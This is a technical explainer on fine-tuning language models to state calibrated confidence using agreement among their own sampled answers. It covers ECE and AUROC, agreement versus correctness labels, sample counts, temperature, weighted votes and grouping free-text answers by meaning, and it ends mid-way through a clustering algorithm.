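# Training a language model's stated confidence on the agreement among its own sampled answers

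## What an agreement label is and what it measures

An agreement label is a number used to train a language model how much confidence to state in an answer. To compute it, a trainer asks the model the same question several times, picks one of the model's answers as the reference, and calculates the fraction of sampled answers that match it. If seven out of ten match, the label is 0.7, and training makes the model more likely to state 70% confidence when asked that question or a similar one.

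The repeated answers can differ because a language model can generate text with some randomness. The model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model can always take the most probable token. This method is called greedy decoding, and it gives more or less the same answer to a question each time. The software can instead draw each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so one answer to "In which English county was Henry I born?" may be Yorkshire and the next Kent.

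Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already had its general training. The trainer supplies examples, each an input with a desired output, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable.

### Stated confidence and how to score it

Verbalized confidence is the confidence that a model states as part of its output, such as "80%". Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it is true. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) argued that well-judged confidence would tell users how far to trust a statement, even one that nobody can check yet, such as an economic forecast.

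Models are bad at stating their confidence unless they are trained to do it. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models, including GPT-4, for their confidence. The figures were mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, but the models were right much less often than that. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) found that the confidence of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B also clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. More training of the ordinary kind doesn't fix the problem, and *Position* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can make calibration worse.

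Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model states 80% on fifty answers, forty of them should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

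ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a model states 0.9 confidence on six of ten answers and three of those six are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.4. If it states 0.5 on the other four and two are right, there is no gap. The ECE, which is 0 at best, averages these gaps weighted by each group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.24.

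Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

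A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Halving all four numbers changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order stays the same. Conversely, a model that is right half the time and states 0.5 on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors, and its AUROC is 0.5 (with ties counted as half). Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1-mini did poorly on both measures when Steyvers and colleagues tested it on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.75. Part of that high ECE comes from their choice of questions, because they had removed some of the questions on which all samples agreed, which the model tends to get right.

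To fine-tune a model to state better confidence, a trainer needs a confidence score for every question, because each training example has to contain the exact text that the model should produce. Steyvers and colleagues used the form "The answer is [x] and my confidence score is [c]". A trivia collection can supply x but not c, because the right score depends on which model is answering. Human confidence can't be used instead, because people and models can find different questions hard. Lin and colleagues observed that GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people at arithmetic problems like 2 × 3 × 7. The trainer therefore has to work out c from the model's own behaviour, and the obvious way is to sample its answers and count how many agree.

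### Two labels from the same ten samples

Which answers to count is less obvious. Suppose a trainer draws ten answers to a multiple-choice question. Seven are A and three are B, and the answer key lists B. The trainer uses the modal (most common) answer, A, as the reference answer.

| | Agreement label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|
| Compares each sample with | the model's reference answer (A) | the answer key (B) |
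| Value for these ten samples | 7/10 = 0.7 | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Estimates the probability that | the model repeats its answer | the model answers correctly |
| Needs an answer key | no | yes |

Xiong and colleagues give the general formula for agreement, in which an answer's confidence is the fraction of sampled answers that match it. The answer being scored need not be the most common one, though it often is. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, uses the same samples to compute both the fraction that give the majority answer and the fraction that are correct.

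If the modal answer is right and serves as the reference, the two labels are equal, because the same samples match both the reference and the key. If the modal answer is wrong, only the remaining samples can be correct, so the correctness label cannot exceed one minus the agreement label. In the example, it equals that limit. If the three remaining samples had been B, C and D, agreement would still be 0.7, but correctness would drop to 0.1. The higher the agreement on a wrong answer, the larger the minimum gap between the two labels.

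An agreement label estimates a property of the model's behaviour, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes as the model's probability of generating the answer. Researchers typically estimate this probability by sampling. It doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. It will be high if the model has learned the fact, but, as Ding warns, it will be just as high if every sample reflects the same misconception or the same preference for a position in the list of options.

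Some researchers want that quantity for its own sake. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) leave correctness to a model's earlier training and aim only to make its wording reflect how its answers are spread. They choose a hedge based on the fraction of samples that do not contradict an answer, so an answer at 0.7 gets the word "likely". By their standard, a model that answers "likely A" in the example has reported its own state faithfully, although A is false. Most users, however, will read "likely" as a statement about whether A is true, and will be misled.

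The correctness label estimates how often a fresh sample would be right, which depends on both the model and the question. This is not quite the probability that a particular displayed answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly in 30% of samples and displays the wrong answer A with 30% confidence, it has stated its success rate correctly even though A is wrong. *Position* separates the two quantities by defining "question-conditioned calibration", in which the model estimates its expected performance before it gives any answer. Trainers who attach a correctness label to one chosen answer conflate them, though this does less harm than mistaking agreement for correctness.

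### A shared name

That mistake is easy to make because the literature uses "self-consistency" for both quantities. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Confidence-Supervised Fine-Tuning and describes its labels as "self-derived", obtained through "consistency across sampled answers". But its formula counts the samples that match the gold answer, the one in the answer key. For the ten samples above, it would produce a label of 30, while an agreement label would be 70.

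*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sets its target by counting the correct samples out of ten and converting the count to a percentage, which requires knowing the right answer. The paper likewise calls these "self-consistency-derived targets" and says they do not come from an "external correctness oracle", but only the samples come from the model alone. When all ten samples give the same wrong answer, Cacioli's rule sets the target at 5%, while the agreement label would be 100%.

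*Position* uses "self-consistency" even more broadly, counting calibration itself as one kind, but acknowledges that for this kind the model cannot compute the accuracy figures and needs an external source of ground truth. The safest way to tell what kind of label a paper uses, whatever name it gives the label, is to check whether the answer key appears in the label's formula. If it does, as with Jang and Cacioli, good results support training on correctness labels but don't show how well agreement labels would have worked.

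### Where the two ideas came from

The name "self-consistency" comes from a method for improving a model's answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering, sampled forty outputs per question, and took a majority vote over the final answers. On grade-school mathematics problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was "highly correlated with accuracy", and suggested that low agreement could indicate low confidence.

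Later evidence suggests a weaker link between agreement and correctness. Ding's audit pooled 265,000 samples, fifty per question in each run, from models of the GPT-4.1 family on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Higher agreement was associated with a correct majority answer under every condition, but the rank correlations (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect ordering) ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. These questions are harder than the ones Wang and colleagues plotted, so the two findings do not contradict each other. But Ding's result means that a trainer cannot assume the link holds on a new set of questions.

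Training on stated confidence began separately, with Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic. They sampled 100 questions of each type, graded GPT-3's answers, and labeled every question of that type with the percentage it got right. This label is a coarser form of the correctness label, and they acknowledged its main defect. A question such as 10 × 10 might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 does poorly on most two-digit multiplications. Sampling several answers to each question removes this defect by giving each question its own label. The agreement label replaces Lin and colleagues' accuracy figure with the fraction Wang and colleagues noticed, the share of a question's sampled answers that agree.

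The main attraction of an agreement label is that it requires no answer key. Eikema and colleagues needed only the model and a set of prompts, so in principle a trainer can label any collection of questions, including ones that no one has graded or that have no settled answer yet. The label also does not require access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies that sell a model through an online interface may not disclose. For free-text answers, trainers must also group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Yorkshire" and "the county of Yorkshire", a step called semantic clustering.

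Fine-tuning also saves computation when the model is used. Anyone can measure agreement without fine-tuning, but the model must then answer every question ten times. Steyvers and colleagues needed the repeated answers only during training, and their fine-tuned models afterwards stated a confidence along with a single answer.

### Four cases

Whether the label trains the model to state appropriate confidence depends on how far the samples agree and whether the model's answer is correct. These two factors vary independently, so the table gives one invented set of ten samples for each combination. The correct answer is B in every set, and the reference answer is the most common one in the set.

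| Case | Ten samples | Agreement label | Correctness label | Effect of the agreement label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 9 B, 1 A | 0.9 | 0.9 | high confidence in a right answer |
| Consistently wrong | 9 A, 1 B | 0.9 | 0.1 | high confidence in a wrong answer |
| Inconsistently right | 4 B, 3 A, 2 C, 1 D | 0.4 | 0.4 | low confidence in a right answer |
| Inconsistently wrong | 4 A, 3 C, 2 B, 1 D | 0.4 | 0.2 | low confidence in a wrong answer |

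How much agreement counts as "consistent" is a matter of convention. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term "self-consistent error" only for questions where all fifteen samples mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. A looser definition also includes questions where most samples share the error.

Using an answer key corrects only one of the two misleading cases. For the consistently wrong question, it lowers the label from 0.9 to 0.1. For the inconsistently right question, the label stays at 0.4 because the model gets that question wrong more often than not, even though the answer it settled on is correct.

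## Drawing the samples and computing the fraction

The modal share of ten samples is only one possible agreement label. A trainer can compare the samples with a different reference answer, change the number of samples, or change how randomly the model answers, and each choice changes the label the same model gets for the same question. The effects are easiest to see with answers that either match exactly or don't, such as numbers and option letters. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question ten times and gives 42 six times, 44 three times and 40 once.

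### Choosing the reference answer

Steyvers and colleagues use the most common answer as the reference. In the example this is 42, which appears in 6 of the 10 samples, so the label is 0.6. Each question gets one label, attached to one answer. If two answers tie for most common, the label is the same for either, but the trainer needs a rule for choosing which answer to attach it to.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, compare the samples with the greedy answer instead. For each of more than 560,000 training questions, they generated one greedy answer and twenty random samples, and the label is the fraction of samples that match the greedy answer. This also gives one label per question, and it saves work on free text because the trainer compares each sample with a single answer instead of sorting them all into groups.

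When a model reasons before answering, its greedy answer can differ from its most likely answer, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, not the most probable final answer. Ni and colleagues treat the two as the same, which is correct for one-token answers. Suppose the model can start on a problem in three ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and leads to 44, while the other two have a probability of 0.3 each and both lead to 42. Greedy decoding answers 44, although 42 comes up in 60% of samples. The label is then about 0.4 if the reference is the greedy answer and 0.6 if it is the most common sampled answer.

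A trainer can also use each sampled answer in turn as the reference, so that each answer gets its own label instead of one label for the whole question. Then 42 gets 0.6, 44 gets 0.3 and 40 gets 0.1. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang et al., 2025) labels every sampled response this way, using a weighted form of the fraction. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) also pairs each sampled prediction with its own calibrated confidence.

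The difference matters if the model later gives an answer other than the reference. A model that has learned to state 60% on this question will also state 60% when it answers 44, which it does only 30% of the time. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show how ordinary calibration scores can miss this problem. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and it always states its success rate on that kind of question as its confidence, whichever answer it gives. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question. Labels assigned to questions rather than to individual answers can at best produce this kind of confidence. That is enough if the model will only ever show its greedy answer, but not if users compare several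 answers.

Trainers also differ on whether the reference counts as a match for itself. The modal answer always does, since it is one of the samples. Ni and colleagues leave the greedy answer out of the count, so their label can be zero. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, put it in. For a main answer c₀ and K further samples c₁ to c_K, their formula is

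confidence(c₀) = (number of answers among c₀, c₁, …, c_K that match c₀) ÷ (K + 1)

Because c₀ always matches itself, the result cannot fall below 1/(K + 1). If the main answer is 42 and the ten samples are those in the example, the confidence is 7/11, or 0.64, instead of 0.60. If the main answer is 38, which no sample repeats, the confidence is 1/11, or 0.09, instead of zero. The difference is slight with ten samples, but the minimum rises to a third with two. A trainer who wants the label to estimate how often the model would repeat its answer should leave c₀ out of the count.

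### Other measures of agreement

The agreement fraction depends only on how many samples match the reference and ignores how the others are spread. Three other measures take the spread into account:

| Measure | Calculation for the ten samples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 6/10 | 0.6 |
| Gap between first and second | 6/10 − 3/10 | 0.3 |
| Entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 nats |
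| Pairwise agreement | (15 + 3) matching pairs ÷ 45 pairs | 0.4 |

Entropy, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they spread over more answers. Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of samples that match. The six 42s form fifteen matching pairs and the three 44s form three, so 18 of the 45 pairs match, a share of 0.4. Comparing each sample with the other nine and averaging the ten fractions gives the same result. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) also compares pairs, but allows any similarity score between 0 and 1, so it can be used for long answers that never match exactly.

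The modal share does not show how the remaining samples are distributed. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) compare two distributions in which the top answer has 50% of the samples. In one, the runner-up has 49%. In the other, nine answers divide the rest equally. The modal share is 0.50 in both, but the gap between the top two answers is 0.01 in one and 0.44 in the other. The paper turns entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.18 for the example with 42. This score cannot distinguish a five–five split between two answers from ten answers that all differ, because it is zero for both.

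They compared the modal share, the gap and the entropy score on eleven models and nine datasets covering mathematics, multi-step questions, planning and relational reasoning, with forty samples per question. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The table gives their averages for six of the models. The last column shows the best method they tried that does not compare samples. For the two GPT models this was verbalized confidence, and for the rest it was the probabilities of the generated tokens.

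| Model | Modal share | Gap | Entropy score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned, then RLHF | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 | 0.523 |

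For each of these models, the three measures differ less from one another than the best of them differs from the alternative, so whether a trainer samples matters more than which measure the trainer picks. Lyu and colleagues recommend the modal share for models that have not been through RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer) and the gap or the entropy score for models that have. They admit that only one pair of models allows a direct comparison with and without RLHF.

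The measures do worse on models that have had instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses to them. For the modal share, Olmo-7B's Brier score rises from 0.202 to 0.239 with instruction tuning and to 0.268 with RLHF, which is worse than stating 50% every time. Mistral-7B's rises from 0.183 to 0.216 with instruction tuning. Some of the increase may come from changes in how often the models are right, which also affects a Brier score. The results are still a concern for trainers, who mostly start from models that already follow instructions.

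For training, the modal share has an advantage over the gap that a Brier score doesn't capture, which is that it estimates the probability that the model will give its answer again. A model trained on the gap would learn to state 30% for an answer that it gives 60% of the time. The lower number might be more accurate if the model is usually overconfident, but the trainer would then be correcting the label by guesswork, and graded answers would correct it better.

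### How many samples to draw

A fraction of ten samples is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, shows how rough. For a fraction p from n samples, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If six of ten samples match a reference chosen beforehand, the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.83. The model might give this answer a third of the time or four-fifths of the time. Sixty matches in a hundred samples would narrow the range to 0.50–0.69. Even ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true share as low as 0.72, so a label of 1.0 from ten samples does not show that the model always gives the same answer.

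These errors go in both directions, but the modal share is also biased upward, because the trainer picks the largest group after seeing the samples. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, each has a true share of 0.5. Two samples are equally likely to agree, giving a modal share of 1, or differ, giving 0.5, so the modal share averages 0.75. The average falls to 0.62 with ten samples and 0.56 with forty, and approaches 0.5 only with very many. The bias is largest where the model is most uncertain, which is where the label should be low.

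Choosing the reference answer independently of the samples avoids this bias. The fraction of fresh samples that match a greedy answer is right on average, even when there are few samples. A trainer who prefers the modal answer can find it in one batch of samples and count matches in another. Pairwise agreement also avoids the bias, but it estimates a different quantity, the chance that two fresh samples agree.

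The first few extra samples help most. Lyu and colleagues varied the number of samples from GPT-3.5-turbo and found that three to five gave much better confidence estimates than one, while the Brier score usually stopped improving after fifteen to twenty. When Ni and colleagues used agreement with the greedy answer as a confidence score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average AUROC on questions from the training collections rose from 0.68 with two samples to 0.71 with five, 0.73 with ten and 0.74 with twenty. Training may need even fewer samples, since a model trained on labels from two samples does nearly as well as one trained on labels from twenty.

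More samples make the agreement fraction more precise, but they don't make it a better guide to whether the answer is correct. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin drew a hundred samples from Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, calibration was barely better than with ten. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) did find gains from extra samples in models that reason at length, but agreement consistently performed worse than the models' stated confidence. Lyu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Anyone training a recent reasoning model should therefore check that its agreement fraction is better than its existing stated confidence before replacing that confidence with the fraction.

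### Temperature

The amount of randomness in the samples depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software draws tokens with the probabilities that the model computes. At temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 favour the likelier tokens, and as T approaches zero the method turns into greedy decoding. If the three answers in the example were single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they would come up this often:

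| Temperature | 42 | 44 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The expected label for 42 rises from 0.60 to 0.84 across the rows, even though the model and its knowledge stay the same. An agreement label is therefore meaningful only with its sampling settings. Published labels differ in these settings, since Steyvers, Ni, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin sampled at temperature 1, Cacioli at 0.7 and Lyu at 0.4.

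There is no such simple conversion for longer answers, because the temperature affects every token. Lowering it can even reduce the share of samples that give the most common answer. In the example where the model has three ways to start, 42 comes up in 60% of samples at temperature 1. If the temperature affects only the choice of how to start, that share falls to 53% at temperature 0.5, and near zero the model always answers 44.

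A very low temperature makes the label useless, since all samples agree whether or not the model knows the answer. *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024) reports that the calibration error of agreement fell slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, from 0.269 to 0.226 under one set of conditions and from 0.333 to 0.303 under another. At temperature 0.7, there can still be few intermediate values. In Cacioli's samples, Gemma 3 4B answered 48% of 2,000 trivia questions correctly in all ten samples and 36% in none, leaving only about 15% in between. These figures count correct answers rather than agreement, but ten correct answers agree with each other, so the agreement label would have been 1.0 for at least 48% of the questions.

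*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but made the majority vote over many samples more accurate, often up to a temperature of about 1. With few samples, the best temperature for the vote was lower. This result is about which answer wins, not how well its share of the samples works as a confidence, but it matters to anyone who trains a model using the most common answer as the reference.

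Some methods vary the temperature. *SIMBA UQ* draws samples at several temperatures and suggests using those from higher temperatures only to judge the answers from lower ones. Huang and colleagues adjust the temperature during generation according to the entropy of the model's output. Without this adjustment, the ECE of their trained Llama model rose only from 8.6% to 9.1% on one mathematics test and from 9.7% to 10.4% on a counting task. Temperature 1 is the natural choice unless a trainer has a special reason to use another, because at temperature 1 the fraction estimates the model's own probability of giving the answer.

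### Weighting the votes

So far every sample has counted equally. Huang and colleagues weight each one by the model's own judgement of it. After each response they ask the model whether the answer is correct, and take the probability that it assigns to "Yes" as the weight c. This quantity is known as P(True). The soft self-consistency score of an answer y is its share of the total weight:

SSC(y) = (sum of c over the samples that give y) ÷ (sum of c over all samples)

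Suppose that in the example each 42 has a weight of 0.5, each 44 a weight of 0.9 and the single 40 a weight of 0.3. The totals are then 3.0, 2.7 and 0.3, which add up to 6.0:

| Answer | Samples | Weight of each | Total weight | Plain fraction | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 44 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The model rates 44 more highly than 42, and the two answers end up with almost the same score. 44 would score higher if each 42 had a weight of only 0.4. The score still needs no answer key, but unlike the plain fraction, it requires the model's token probabilities.

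Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Doubling all of them would leave every soft score unchanged, so overconfidence that affects all answers equally cancels out. Weighting helps when right answers get more weight than wrong answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how often this happens on nine models and four datasets, by pairing a right and a wrong response to the same question. The right response had the higher P(True) in 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With a stated confidence of 0 or 1, the figure was only 52%, although that method had the best calibration of those they tested.

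That modest advantage is enough to help choose an answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues also weight votes, after rescaling the weights to sharpen their differences, but they use the totals to pick the final answer, not to label it. With ten samples per question, votes weighted by P(True) were as accurate as unweighted votes with an average of 18.6 samples. They illustrate why with a model that is right 60% of the time when there is only one possible wrong answer. A plain majority needs forty samples to be right 90% of the time, but fewer than ten are enough if right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones.

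The evidence that weighting also improves confidence scores is mixed. When Huang and colleagues removed the soft score from their training method, the ECE of their Llama model rose from 8.6% to 10.9% on the mathematics test and from 9.7% to 16.0% on the counting task. However, Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared weighted and plain agreement directly, without training, and found that weighting raised the ECE for all four small models they tested on trivia and for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder factual questions. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.236 to 0.299. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they come from different kinds of question, and the first measures a model after fine-tuning while the second measures the score itself. But neither is a reason to assume that the soft score will be the better label for factual questions.

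Weighting has no effect when the samples are unanimous. If all ten give the same answer, the numerator and denominator are equal and the soft score is 1, even if the model gives that answer only a 10% probability of being correct.

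## Deciding which sampled answers agree

Free-text answers are harder to count than numbers or option letters because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The model answers Paris 90% of the time, but a trainer who counted each wording separately would teach it to state only 50% confidence in that answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, without grouping by meaning, consistency measures in general give a perfect score only when all the responses use identical words.

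The trainer first has to group the samples by meaning, and the label depends on the test used to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers "In which English county was Henry I born?" ten times, saying "Yorkshire" three times, "It was Yorkshire" twice, "Selby, Yorkshire" three times and "Lancashire" twice.

| Test | Sizes of the groups | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| String match | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.3 |
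| Mutual entailment | 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 |
| One-way entailment | 8, 2 | 0.8 |

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Yorkshire" and "It was Yorkshire" entail each other. "Selby, Yorkshire" entails "Yorkshire", because the town is in the county, but "Yorkshire" does not entail "Selby, Yorkshire". A test that requires entailment in both directions therefore separates the Selby answers from the others, while a test that requires it in only one direction, whichever that is, groups them together.

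The right figure depends on what the user wants to know. This question asks for a county, and eight of the ten answers name the same one, so 0.8 is the best label for "Yorkshire". If the question were "Where was Henry I born?", the town would be part of the answer and 0.5 would be easier to defend.

### Five tests of sameness

| Test | Two answers match if | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
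| String match | they are identical after normalization | almost none | splits different wordings of one answer |
| Word overlap | they share enough words | almost none | merges sentences that differ in one decisive word |
| Embedding similarity | their vectors are close enough | one pass of an encoder per answer | merges related but different answers |
| Mutual entailment | a small model finds that each entails the other | two passes of the small model per comparison | splits answers that differ in detail or order |
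| Language-model judge | a large model replies that they mean the same | one or two calls to the large model per comparison | treats irrelevant detail as a difference |

Normalization usually means lowercasing the text and removing punctuation and articles. These steps don't turn "It was Yorkshire" into "Yorkshire". A trainer could add a rule that strips "It was", which would raise the label in the example from 0.3 to 0.5, but no list of rules covers every way a model can begin a sentence. It is easier to tell the model to answer in as few words as possible.

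Word overlap misses some answers that agree and matches some that don't. "Yorkshire" shares one of two distinct words with "Selby, Yorkshire" but only one of three with "It was Yorkshire". With a threshold of one half, the Selby answers match "Yorkshire" and the plain paraphrases don't, which gives a label of 0.6 for the wrong reasons. The test does even worse on full sentences. "Henry I was born in Yorkshire" and "Henry I was born in Lancashire" share five of their seven distinct words, so they match, although they can't both be true.

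An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) recommends averaging this similarity over all pairs of responses, which avoids deciding whether any two answers are the same. An agreement label, however, needs a yes or no for each sample, which requires setting a threshold on the similarity.

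It is hard to set a threshold for agreement that is loose enough to accept paraphrases but still separates answers that differ in one detail. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D, which is wrong by one letter.

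Mutual entailment compares what the answers assert. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They put the question in front of each answer, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a statement on its own and so entails nothing. The model then labels the pair in both directions, and the answers match only if both labels are "entailment". This takes little compute. DeBERTa-large has 1.5 billion parameters, while the main model in their headline experiments had 30 billion. Wang and Stengel-Eskin used an even smaller NLI model, with 184 million parameters, which accounted for less than 1% of their total computation.

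A general-purpose language model can do the same job. Farquhar and colleagues show it the question and two answers, ask whether the first semantically entails the second, and allow the same three replies. They chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. One can also ask directly whether two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question, as they did with GPT-4 when grading against the reference answers. This takes one call instead of two, but it doesn't show which answer is more specific.

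Entailment judges of both kinds can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the clustering put them in separate groups, so the model appeared uncertain about something it had answered correctly. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* reports that two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated failed the entailment test because they gave the information in a different order.

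One way to use a large model with less compute is to show it all the answers in one prompt and ask which is most consistent with the rest. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compared this method with word overlap and with embeddings produced by adding six trainable tokens to the end of each response. They trained the tokens so that responses with the same answer had similar embeddings. The table shows how often each method, given ten responses from Llama 3.1 8B, chose one from the largest group with the same answer.

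| Method | Trivia questions | Programming tasks | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.9% | 66.5% | none |
| Word overlap | 79.9% | 69.5% | 0.03% |
| One prompt with all responses | 76.8% | 72.0% | 7.4% |
| Trained embeddings | 91.9% | 80.5% | 0.2% |

The single prompt was hardly better than chance on trivia. Oh and Lee observe that a model shown all the responses often picks the one its own reasoning favours, even when most of the others disagree. A trainer measuring agreement should therefore ask only whether pairs of answers mean the same thing. The trained embeddings did much better than the single prompt, though their training data included trivia questions and the method requires access to the model's internals. All these figures also come from an easier test than labelling, since a method can pick a member of the largest group and still misjudge the group's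 size.

### Strict and loose entailment

Trainers can loosen the entailment test when it separates too many matching answers. DeBERTa missed more true matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did, so when Farquhar and colleagues used it, they counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This is the one-way rule that gives 0.8 in the example. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) goes further and groups two answers whenever the NLI model finds no contradiction, even if neither entails the other. It uses the groups as options in a multiple-choice question, where compatible options would confuse the model. In an agreement label, this rule would count answers as support merely because they are compatible with the reference.

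Wang and Stengel-Eskin use a stricter test. They average the probabilities of entailment in the two directions and require the average to exceed 0.9. Since neither probability can be more than 1, both must be above 0.8, so "Selby, Yorkshire" would not match "Yorkshire", which does not entail it.

A loose rule also makes it important to track which answer entails which. Under the one-way rule, "Selby, Yorkshire" belongs to a group of eight, but only three of the ten samples mention Selby. If the trainer labels "Selby, Yorkshire" 0.8, the model learns to be confident about a town it usually leaves out. The trainer can avoid this by counting only the samples that entail the answer being labeled. Eight samples entail "Yorkshire", so its label is 0.8, and three entail "Selby, Yorkshire", so its label is 0.3.

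### Building the groups

Comparing every pair among ten samples takes 45 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues avoid most of them with a greedy algorithm, which settles each answer's group once and never revises it:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own and make it the group's representative.
2. Compare the next answer with the representative of each existing group in turn.
3. If it matches a representative, add it to that group.
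4. If it matches none, open a new group with this answer as the representative.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every answer has a group.

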